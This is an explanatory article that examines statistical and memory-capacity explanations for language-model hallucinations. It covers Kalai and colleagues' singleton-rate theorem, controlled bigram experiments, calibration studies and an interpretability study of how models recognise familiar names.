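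δ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can estimate it from samples of both. It is a weak measure of miscalibration because it uses only one threshold.

For an unlisted person, V contains the true date and "I don't know", and E contains the 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. Both birthday models give every date a lower probability than this, so both accept "I don't know" and reject all the dates, including the true one. Because the true date makes up a quarter of the test examples, err_iiv is 0.25 for both.

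For the calibrated model, δ is zero because "I don't know" makes up half of its output and half of the real text. The inequality then gives a minimum error rate of 49.5%, very close to the actual 49.9%. The cautious model answers "I don't know" 99% of the time, compared with 50% in the real text, so δ is 0.49 and the minimum falls to 0.45%. Its actual error rate is 1%. The cautious model is no better than the calibrated one at distinguishing valid replies from false ones, and makes fewer errors only because it abstains so much more often.

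### The proof

The judge can accept an error or reject a valid output, and the proof deals with these mistakes separately.

Take the accepted errors first. Each of them appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|). The judge accepted it because the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes it more than twice as often as the test presents it. Added up over all the accepted errors, this gives

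$$\hat{p}(\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{E}) \;\geq\; 2\,D(\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{E})$$

Now let B be the set of all outputs that the judge rejects. A valid output appears in the test half as often as in the source, so doubling the judge's mistakes in B gives p(B), the share of real text that the judge would reject. The model's own output falls in B about as often, with a difference of at most δ. Very little of that output can be valid, since there are only |V| valid outputs and each one in B has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is errors:

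$$\hat{p}(\mathcal{B} \cap \mathcal{E}) \;\geq\; p(\mathcal{B}) - \delta - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;=\; 2\,D(\mathcal{B} \cap \mathcal{V}) - \delta - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}$$

Adding the two inequalities gives the result. The factor of 2 undoes the coin toss, which halved the weight of the real text.

The argument also works when the model answers questions. The only changes, in both the inequality and the threshold, are that |V| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any question and |E| becomes the smallest number of erroneous replies to any question. Kalai and colleagues assume the training data consists of ideal dialogues, with questions like those the model will later face. They concede that this assumption is unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails.

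The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or was trained. The inequality also holds for a model that rarely hallucinates, in which case either judging is easy or δ is large.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that pretraining should push δ towards zero. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every output above the threshold by a number s, and then scale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. With natural logarithms, the loss becomes

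$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s) = \mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) - p(\mathcal{T})\ln s + \ln\left(1 - \hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) + s\,\hat{p}(\mathcal{T})\right)$$

The slope of this curve at s = 1, where the model is unchanged, is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s will lower the loss.

In the cautious birthday model, only "I don't know" is above the threshold. The slope is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so reducing s lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 1/99, where the probability of abstaining has dropped from 99% to 50% and the cautious model has become the calibrated one. Pretraining that kept reducing the loss would therefore undo the model's caution.

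This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment and that training gets close to a point where small adjustments no longer help, so it doesn't prove that every pretrained model has a small δ. But the adjustment needs only one number for all questions, so a large model can probably make it.

A bad model can also have a small δ. In the unlisted-birthday example, a model that never abstains and gives each of the 365 dates equal probability has a δ of zero, because 1/365 is just below the threshold for accepting an answer. Yet 99.7% of its replies are false, and its loss is infinite whenever the text contains "I don't know".

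In OpenAI's preprint, Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that would never hallucinate. It would answer questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would be terrible at predicting ordinary text, with a large δ. They therefore call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Post-training can make a model more cautious, and they blame the way tests are scored for the fact that it hasn't gone further.

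### Questions with one answer in the training data

The inequality is of little use until we know how hard the judging is. Kalai and colleagues work this out for a world of purely arbitrary facts. Each question c has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is picked at random, with equal probabilities and independently of every other question. When the question comes up in a text, the reply is the correct answer with probability α_c and "I don't know" otherwise. Some questions can be far more common than others, and α_c can vary by question.

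The singleton rate, sr, is now the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. An "I don't know" counts towards N but not as an answer. By the Good–Turing argument, sr estimates the probability that the next text will answer a question that the training data never answered. If 40% of questions are about unlisted birthdays and the texts answer half of them, this probability is 20%.

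The theorem says that for any training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays m is 364, so 2/m is only 0.0055. The last term is an allowance for unlucky samples, and it is large unless there is a lot of data. With a singleton rate of 0.2, the theorem gives the following minimum error rates.

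| Training examples (N) | Allowance for unlucky samples | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | No guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ |

The bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, until N reaches about 330,000. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should get at least 20% of them wrong. That is a fair approximation for a calibrated model with a huge training set. This error rate covers replies to all questions, including easy ones about Einstein, whereas nearly all the dates a model gives for unlisted people are wrong.

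Kalai and colleagues prove the lower bound with a technique from the no-free-lunch theorem, treating the answers to unseen questions as if they were drawn at random after training. Suppose the judge accepts 100 of the 365 dates for an unlisted person. It wrongly rejects the true date with probability 265/365 and wrongly accepts a random false date with probability 100/365. These average to one half, and they would do so however many dates the judge accepted, so it does no better than a coin toss on unlisted birthdays. Doubling its overall error rate therefore gives about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. Much of the sampling allowance covers the possibility that the training data missed one very common question and the model guessed it correctly, which would noticeably lower the total error rate.

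They also construct a calibrated model that does almost as well as the theorem permits. Like the calibrated birthday model, it memorizes every answer in the training data. For any other question, it abstains as often as the texts do, and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and 100 million examples, at most 20.1% of its replies are wrong, compared with the theoretical minimum of 18.0%. The construction relies on the model having the correct abstention rate for each question, including questions that are not in the training data.

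Abstentions in the training data help, but the calibrated model still makes up dates in proportion to how often the writers of the texts answered questions about unlisted people. If they had answered a quarter of those questions instead of half, the model would have made up half as many dates.

### Capitals, letters and pronouns

Hardly any country capitals are singletons. If the singleton rate is zero, the theorem sets no minimum error rate, and with 100 million examples the memorizing model would get at most 0.13% of its answers wrong. Birthdays and dates of death are often singletons, because for many people the only published record is an obituary that appeared once.

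These numbers assume that each fact can be written in only one way, as when a question specifies the date format. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when a fact can be worded in several ways.

The reduction also covers errors not caused by missing facts. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models read text in fragments such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so counting letters is awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1.

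Trigram models fail in a similar way. "She lost it and was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind", and the same words starting with "He" should be followed by "his mind". A trigram model predicts from only the previous two words, which are "out of" in both cases. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common and those are the only possible endings. More training data wouldn't help, but a model that uses the whole sentence can get both right.

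In cases like this, where each question has exactly one valid reply and abstaining isn't allowed, δ drops out of the inequality:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}$$

Here C is the smallest number of possible replies to any question, and opt is the lowest error rate any model of the given kind can achieve as a judge, using its best threshold. For the trigram model, C is 2 and opt is one half, so the minimum is one half. For an unlisted birthday, C is 365 and opt is also one half, because no judge can expect to do better than chance, so the minimum is 364/365.

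A model that has to name a date will therefore be wrong 364 times out of 365, however well calibrated it is. Calibration matters only when the model can abstain, because it then determines how often the model does so. A longer context or a written chain of reasoning can fix the errors with pronouns and letters, but it can't supply a date that nobody wrote down.

### Objections

Andy Haupt raised the most direct doubt about the reduction at a Stanford reading group in October 2025. In the slides, *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Haupt, 2025), Haupt accepted that δ and |V|/|E| are small but found it less clear that the classification is hard. The doubt is reasonable, because the inequality implies almost nothing about how often the model errs if the classification is easy.

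Purely arbitrary facts are hard to judge because every answer is assumed to be equally likely and unrelated to the others. Birthdays fit this assumption well. When facts are partly predictable, a judge could use the clues to do better than chance, and the minimum error rate would be lower by an amount that would have to be measured.

Kalai and colleagues don't measure err_iiv for a real model. Vempala, presenting the work with OpenAI colleagues, called it "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version cites experiments by Miao and Kearns as largely supporting the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. Those experiments are evidence for the theorem's prediction about arbitrary facts, but they don't show how hard it is to judge validity elsewhere.

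Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, question whether calibration is the only thing that stops models from abstaining. They point out that assuming calibration forces a model to put probability on facts it has never seen, and they drop that assumption. In their setting, any statement outside the training data counts as false, so the model only has to recognize the facts it has seen and could safely abstain on everything else. With unlimited memory, it would never make a mistake.

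With limited memory it still hallucinates. Guo and Li prove that when true statements are rare among plausible ones, and the model's loss is the usual logarithmic one, the best use of the memory is to give high confidence to all the facts and the same high confidence to some of the falsehoods. A model that recognizes every stored fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of the falsehoods needs at least

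$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \text{ bits per fact}$$

A model needs 6.6 bits per stored fact to limit the share of falsehoods it accepts to 1%. At that rate, if the mistakes are independent, it will mistake at least one date for a stored birthday for about 97% of unlisted people, because each has 365 possible birthdays. Reducing that figure to 1% would take about 15 bits per stored birthday. A model therefore needs extra memory to recognize which birthdays it doesn't know, even if nothing in its training rewards guessing. The memorizing model of Kalai and colleagues avoids this problem because it stores every answer perfectly.

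*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) also discusses a cause beyond missing data. It distinguishes the statistical obstacle from a structural one, which can arise when a model combines conflicting pieces of knowledge. The structural obstacle is unlikely to explain an invented birthday, since a model with no information about the date has nothing to combine.

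The reduction also counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like a biography with ten, and it doesn't clearly classify a hedged answer such as "Perhaps 10 September" as valid or as an error. OpenAI's preprint acknowledges both limits and adds that stating exact probabilities can produce strange sentences, such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) agrees that abstention and better calibration can reduce hallucinations, but argues that the task still fails because the model's picture of the world is incomplete. Someone who wanted to send a birthday card, for example, still doesn't have the date. The paper prefers remedies meant to supply the missing fact, such as letting the model search the web or a collection of documents.

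Search is the better remedy when the date can be found. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but they note that some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will remain unanswerable. When a search finds nothing, the model must still choose between guessing and saying "I don't know".

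## Controlled training data: do one-off facts cause false statements?

Testing Kalai and Vempala's prediction requires knowing which statements are true, how common each one is in the source, and how often each appears in the training data. Nobody knows all of this for the web, so in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns built a small dataset of statements about movies for which they could determine all three.

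### A world of 20,000 movies

Each fact in this world is a row listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, such as "Timothée Chalamet, Zendaya, Dune: Part Two, Denis Villeneuve, Science Fiction, 2024". Miao and Kearns took 20,000 such rows from the movie database IMDb and counted every other combination as false.

To control the singleton rate, the researchers drew the number of copies of each row from a chosen probability distribution, then picked 5,000 training rows at random from the enlarged collection. Under a Pareto distribution, a few movies can have far more copies than the rest, and one parameter sets how uneven the copy counts are. Changing that parameter moved the singleton rate from about 80% to almost zero.

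They trained a bigram model, which picks each entry based only on the one before it. The model then generated 5,000 rows. The hallucination rate was the share of these that were not among the 20,000 true rows, so a true row about a movie missing from the training data did not count as a hallucination.

They measured miscalibration much as Kalai and Vempala define it, with statements sorted into narrow bins by the model's probability:

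$$\mathrm{Mis}(g,p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{B} |p(B) - g(B)|$$

where g(B) is the model's total probability for the statements in bin B and p(B) is their true share of the source.

### How closely the results follow the bound

The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 45% as the singleton rate rose from 0 to 80%. A Zipf distribution, which is also lopsided, gave similar results.

Hallucination rises with the singleton rate, as predicted, but the slope is only about 0.56. With 5,000 training rows, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is 0.09 at 99% confidence, so at a singleton rate of 80% a perfectly calibrated model should hallucinate in at least 71% of its output. The bigram model's 45% is compatible with this only if its miscalibration was at least 0.26. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration was low at low singleton rates and rose with them, but they used the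 bound as an approximate guide and didn't try to verify it exactly.

A bigram model is likely to be badly calibrated in this setting. It never generates a pair of entries it hasn't seen, so it can't produce a movie title that is missing from the training data, even when such titles make up most of the source.

The other two distributions they tried, Gaussian and Poisson, give most movies a similar number of copies. With Gaussian data the singleton rate stayed between 70% and 90% whatever the settings, and its correlation with hallucination was much weaker. The narrow range is a matter of arithmetic. If all 20,000 movies are equally common, the chance that a given training row appears only once among the 5,000 is

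$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{4{,}999} \approx 0.78$$

however many copies each movie has. A narrow range makes any correlation harder to see, so this result doesn't count for much against the theory. It does mean that most of the evidence comes from lopsided data, where a lower singleton rate also means that a few movies dominate. Miao and Kearns themselves suggest that the model does better on such data because it memorizes the frequent pairs.

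The bigram model's short memory also causes errors when the correct facts are in its training data. After writing "Science Fiction", it picks a year from all the science-fiction rows in that data, regardless of the title. If eight of ten such rows are copies of *Dune: Part Two*, it will write 2024 at least 80% of the time. If the ten rows are different movies from different years, it will usually get the year wrong. Miao and Kearns report that models with longer memories hallucinated less, other things being equal, but that the relationships between the three quantities stayed the same.

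They also tested Gemini, Google's large language model, without retraining it. They invented a million statements about secret messages found in caves, each with a made-up name, a made-up city and a random string of characters, and put more than 1,000 statements at a time into the prompt. Over 100 rounds with Pareto data, Gemini's hallucination rate rose as the singleton rate went from 10% to 90%. They found no relationship with Gaussian data, where the singleton rate again ranged only from 70% to 90%. Nobody can guess a random string, so Gemini could write a true statement only by copying one from the prompt. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model copies when statements in its prompt are repeated, which is quite different from recalling facts learned in pretraining.

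### Making a model miscalibrated on purpose

Since the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, a model that is overconfident about facts it has seen should be able to hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns tested this by training a bigram model, then adding the counts from some of the training rows a second time. They didn't change the training set, so the singleton rate stayed the same.

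In a toy version, two science-fiction movies each appear once, and their rows share only the genre. The model is equally likely to start with either movie, reproduces that movie's row up to "Science Fiction", and then picks one of the two years at random. The table shows the effect of doubling the counts for the first movie or for both. The loss is calculated assuming that the two movies are equally common in real text.

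| | Original counts | First movie doubled | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct row about the first movie | 25% | 44% | 25% |
| Correct row about the second movie | 25% | 11% | 25% |
| False row | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| Average loss (natural logarithms) | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.39 |

Doubling one movie's count in the training data reduces the falsehoods, but the model becomes a worse predictor and writes much less often about the other movie. Doubling both counts changes nothing, because only their ratio matters.

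The real experiment followed the same pattern. Miscalibration jumped when Miao and Kearns upweighted the first 312 rows, about 6% of the training set, and stayed high as they upweighted more. It returned to its starting level only when they had upweighted nearly all 5,000 rows. Hallucination fell as miscalibration rose, with the largest reductions, of up to 50%, in the training sets with the highest singleton rates. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) cite a reduction of up to 40% from the 2026 version of the work.

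When Ramesh and colleagues repeated the bigram experiment, upweighting facts had a smaller benefit. Their world had 25,000 possible statements about a person, a food and a place, of which 2,000 were true, and they trained on 200 samples. Although they duplicated each chosen fact ten times, hallucination fell only modestly, and it did not fall steadily as they upweighted more facts. The test is weak because a training set this small gives noisy results and 8% of random combinations are true. Still, it suggests that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the setup.

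The same experiment showed that miscalibration can also increase hallucination. It reduces hallucination only if it favors statements in the training data. Ramesh and colleagues were studying differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to training so that no single example has much influence on the model. In the bigram model, the noise moved probability onto pairs that had never occurred, and hallucination rose steadily with the amount of noise. They saw a similar effect in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. When it wrote articles on AI topics, an automated checker found support for 37.7% of its claims after ordinary training and 31.6% under the stricter of two privacy settings.

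When a model has little memory, greater confidence in true statements can come with greater confidence in false ones. Guo and Li trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to tell which random strings were true and which were false. They varied how much the true strings counted in training, and when the models were more confident in those strings, they also accepted a much larger share of the false ones with high confidence. This doesn't contradict the bigram result, because these models judged statements rather than writing them, but a chatbot with limited memory has to both judge and write statements.

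### Should developers keep duplicates?

Developers usually remove duplicate documents from training data, partly to stop models from memorizing them. Miao and Kearns argue that their results justify putting selected duplicates back, particularly during post-training.

Repeating documents in pretraining can make models worse, though. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on a fixed amount of text, of which 90% was new and 10% came from a smaller pool of repeated documents. They varied how many times each document in the pool appeared. At the worst setting for each model, the loss on unseen text was 1.0 to 4.2% higher than without repetition. For the largest model, this was equivalent to wasting a third of the computation. The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats, about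 155 for the largest model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that more capable models also treat differently worded documents with the same meaning as duplicates, so the problem may grow with scale.

*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a large multilingual training set, supports removing duplicates and then repeating selected documents. Its developers recorded how many copies of each document there were, removed the duplicates, and used quality filters to decide which documents to repeat. Models trained with this repetition were better than models trained without it. Neither this work nor that of Chudnovsky and colleagues establishes how repetition affects hallucination in a large pretrained model, which a developer would need to know before following Miao and Kearns's advice.

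Removing duplicates also makes the singleton rate misleading. The ten lunch posts in the earlier example had a singleton rate of 30%. Removing the repeated posts would leave six, each reporting a different lunch, and raise the singleton rate to 100%, but the chance that the next post reports a new lunch would still be about 30%. Duplicating every post would instead lower the singleton rate to zero without teaching the model anything about unseen lunches. The Good–Turing estimate works only on a random sample from the source, and a training set that developers have edited in these ways is no longer a random sample.

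### Tests on larger models

Uzunoglu and colleagues ran the large-model experiment most similar to Miao and Kearns's. They fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b to propose chemical formulas for materials with given elements and properties. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100%, counting an example as a singleton if no other training example had the same set of elements. They were mainly interested in discoveries, meaning correct formulas absent from the training data, but they also measured false formulas in gpt-oss-20b.

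On materials held out from the database snapshot used for training, a higher singleton rate led to more false formulas and more discoveries, as the theory predicts. But on materials added to the database up to ten months later, a higher singleton rate led to fewer false formulas. Between 98% and 99% of the model's output was new at every singleton rate, so that share could barely increase. A higher singleton rate instead shifted output from false formulas to correct ones. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%.

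Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the reversal to a change in the data, since 72% of the later materials had element combinations absent from the training data. The theorem applies to new samples from the same source as the training data, and users' questions may come from a very different one. Chemical formulas also partly follow rules, so a model can learn to guess them better, which it can't do with birthdays.

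In a further experiment, they kept the number of examples at 10,000 and the number of element sets at 5,000 while varying the singleton rate from 0 to 40%. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate, so variety alone can't explain their results. Miao and Kearns's Pareto data doesn't separate variety from the singleton rate. But repeating the training data three or five times made calibration worse at high singleton rates and removed the link between singletons and discoveries. A single pass gave the most discoveries when singletons were common. Repetition can therefore reduce the number of correct guesses a model makes about partly predictable facts.

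Studies of natural text find other causes besides rare facts. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced the software packages that eight models had invented and found that, for one model, about 72% of the names appeared in pretraining corpora. But when models described historical events that never happened, the training data seldom supported the false details. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) examined OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that popular facts tend to displace less popular ones in its output, so even a fact that appears many times can be displaced by a more common one. The hallucination rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the facts' relative popularity.

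It isn't clear how to count a fact's appearances in natural text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that OLMo models recognize a fact more readily when its subject is mentioned often and its object rarely than when the same fact is stated in reverse. One appearance may therefore be enough for a model to answer a question in one direction but not in the other.

### Calibration before and after post-training

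Kalai and colleagues predict that a chatbot that has learned not to hallucinate will be poorly calibrated. The best-known evidence is still a pair of GPT-4 charts from OpenAI in 2023, and later measurements have produced conflicting results.

Several papers support the charts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide training, damage calibration even when accuracy improves. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models tended to be overconfident, as expected from training that rewards the answer most likely to be right. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and found that the pretrained version was well calibrated, while the chat version's answers depended more on the question's wording.

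*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite in Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models. Post-trained versions had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than the pretrained ones, and more reliably gave correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Both results held for all three confidence measures and across model sizes.

The way researchers ask the question may explain part of the disagreement. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in the chat format, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

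These studies also measure something different from the calibration in the theorem. The cautious birthday model is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but it could correctly answer "1 in 365" if asked how likely a particular date was to be right. Post-training could therefore make a model's stated confidence more accurate and its text predictions less accurate. The Qwen3 results don't refute Kalai and colleagues. The overconfidence of other chat models doesn't confirm their account either, since an overconfident model may hallucinate more. A proper test would measure both a model's false statements and δ, the gap between its output and real text, before and after post-training.

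Experiments on small models with controlled training data provide good evidence that more one-off facts lead to more false statements when the facts are arbitrary and the test resembles the training data. The evidence that deliberate miscalibration helps is weaker, because the gains vary and the model becomes a worse predictor. No comparable test exists for the leading chatbots, whose developers keep their training data private. The singleton rate is a plausible explanation for why these chatbots invent birthdays, but nobody can yet use it to predict how often a particular chatbot will do so.

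## Book and article references: storing facts that have no pattern

In 2023, a New York court fined lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Kalai and Vempala mention the fine at the start of their paper, but their theorem doesn't explain invented references well. Even an article that nobody has cited is usually listed on its authors' CVs, on their universities' websites and in several competing indexes that are meant to be complete. Apart from work published in the last day or so, references should therefore have a low singleton rate, so the theorem sets almost no minimum for how often a model invents them.

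Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as the cause. A model may have far more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) than there are articles in the world, but those parameters also have to hold grammar, arithmetic, geography and everything else the model has learned. Unlike a database, which keeps each record separately and returns nothing when no record matches, a network stores everything in the same parameters and gives some probability to every possible continuation, whether or not it has stored the right one.

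### What an arbitrary fact costs

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of 365 equally likely dates takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, which is also the loss from not knowing the date. A model can store those bits or incur them as loss each time the birthday comes up, but no general rule lets it avoid both. A thousand birthdays take about 8,500 bits, whereas one rule for comparing numbers covers every inequality.

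General knowledge can reduce the information a model must store for some facts, but it doesn't remove the arbitrary part. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. A model that knows some history can narrow this to about 500 years, but choosing among those still takes about 9 bits. Similarly, a model can learn which surnames, journals and title words are common in structural engineering, but it can't work out from these who wrote which article. It can therefore produce a reference in which every detail looks right but the article doesn't exist.

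Training also favors rules over facts. Storing a birthday that appears three times in the training data saves about 26 bits of loss in total, while a grammatical rule might save a fraction of a bit in each of a billion sentences. Guo and Li argue that structured knowledge and random facts compete for the same memory, and structured knowledge takes priority because it lowers the loss more.

If arbitrary facts can't be compressed, better training methods should do little to help a model of a given size recall them. Li tested this with 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, mostly about facts such as founding years and the work of little-known researchers. Among 93 models with published parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models did no measurably better than older ones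 of the same size, although small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. This is good evidence that size limits factual recall, though Li notes that some models score lower than they could because they refuse to answer.

### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small models on data with no patterns. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. After training, they calculated how many bits it would still take to write down each sequence with the model's help. If a sequence still took 104 bits, for example, the model had stored the other 600. They then trained models on more and more sequences until the total stored stopped rising.

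Storage leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter in models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the task. An earlier estimate using made-up biographical facts was about 2, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for memorizing random labels. Guo and Li got only about 0.2 bits per adjustable parameter when they added facts to an existing model using a method that makes small changes to it.

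At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. The model could hold 3.4 billion birthdays if it held nothing else. But references are longer. If each one took 200 bits beyond what a good guess supplies, a hundred million of them would fill about 70% of that capacity.

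Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. The models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, then relied more on patterns that many passages share. A model that treated references the same way would keep the general form of an engineering article but lose the particular articles.

### Why rare facts are worth storing

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why a model would be less accurate if a developer saved capacity by making it ignore anything that appears only once in its training data. Feldman measures memorization by how much the chance of a right answer rises when the example is in the training data. That chance can rise from 1/365 to nearly 1 for a stranger's birthday, but it barely changes for an inequality, because the model can work out the answer from other examples.

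A program that learns to recognize birds from n photographs may have only one example of some views, such as a certain kind of bird from an unusual angle. A few of these views will almost never come up again, while others will make up about one in n of all future photographs. The program can't distinguish the two from a single example, so to be right about the views that recur, it has to memorize the others too.

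Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error rate:

$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of singletons the program gets wrong})$$

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a singleton, an item that has appeared exactly once in the training data. In Feldman's example there are 50,000 possible items and 50,000 training examples, and the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and τ₁ is 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, a program that guesses on singletons gets 90% of those 8,500 examples wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to its error rate. This is a large loss, since the best possible error rate is about 15%.

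The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and text supported the theory, but questions how far the formal results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

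Feldman's argument is about the value of memorizing rather than guessing. A language model that has stored an obscure article can give the correct reference when somebody needs it. But Feldman's theoretical model doesn't limit memory, so it doesn't settle what should happen when the rare facts won't all fit.

### Forgetting, abstaining or answering wrongly

A model with too little memory for all the facts could forget some, hold all of them with middling confidence, or accept some falsehoods as facts. Guo and Li prove that with a logarithmic loss, accepting some falsehoods makes the best use of the memory.

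To see why, suppose a store keeps a short code for each true reference and accepts any reference whose code is on its list. It will accept every true reference, but also any false reference whose code happens to match a stored one, which is more likely when the codes are shorter. The codes don't distinguish these false matches from true ones, so the store has to assign both the same confidence.

With 3.3 bits per fact, for instance, about 10% of falsehoods match. If the store is then tested on equal numbers of facts and falsehoods, its best policy is to give everything that matches a confidence of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%, and everything else zero. The store is perfectly calibrated on this test, because 91% of the matches are facts. Raising the confidence threshold for answering doesn't help, because a threshold above 91% rejects every fact and any threshold below it accepts every falsehood that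 matches.

Designers can do better if they are willing to lose some facts from the start. Let a be the share of facts the store accepts and ε the share of falsehoods it accepts. When facts are rare, Guo and Li's minimum memory is

$$\text{bits per fact} = a\log_2\frac{a}{\varepsilon} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a subject has 20 real articles and 100,000 plausible but unused titles, and the store has 6.6 bits for each real article. The formula gives these choices.

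| Real articles accepted | Share of invented titles accepted | Invented titles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 18 | 0.42% | About 420 |
| 10 | 0.0025% | 2 or 3 |

Rejecting half the real articles removes nearly all the invented ones, but never all of them, and it makes the store much less useful to somebody who wants a full reading list. As ε approaches zero, the memory needed grows without limit unless the store rejects every real article too.

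Guo and Li tested the theory on a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B. They trained it on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, and mixed in false ones. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher codes. The model stored 14 to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made. This overhead was about the same for ISBNs as for random numbers, so the format of ISBNs did not help the model memorize which ones existed.

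This shows that a shortage of memory can by itself produce confident errors. But the experiments trained models to judge individual claims, while a chatbot writes references after training on many other tasks. So the theory is a plausible but unproven explanation for the lawyers' invented cases.

### When a name seems familiar

A chatbot could avoid many of these errors by detecting when it lacks the details. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default, and that a familiar name could turn this default off. The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact.

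Anthropic's researchers asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

The researchers found that Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known answer" features that are active for Michael Jordan. When they turned these features down far enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy as well. The paper it had named was a sensible guess for somebody known for deep learning, but the reply didn't present it as a guess.

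In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) also found internal signals for whether a model recognizes something it can recall facts about. Neither finding explains every invented reference. Anthropic's researchers had to change the features by much more than they vary naturally, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

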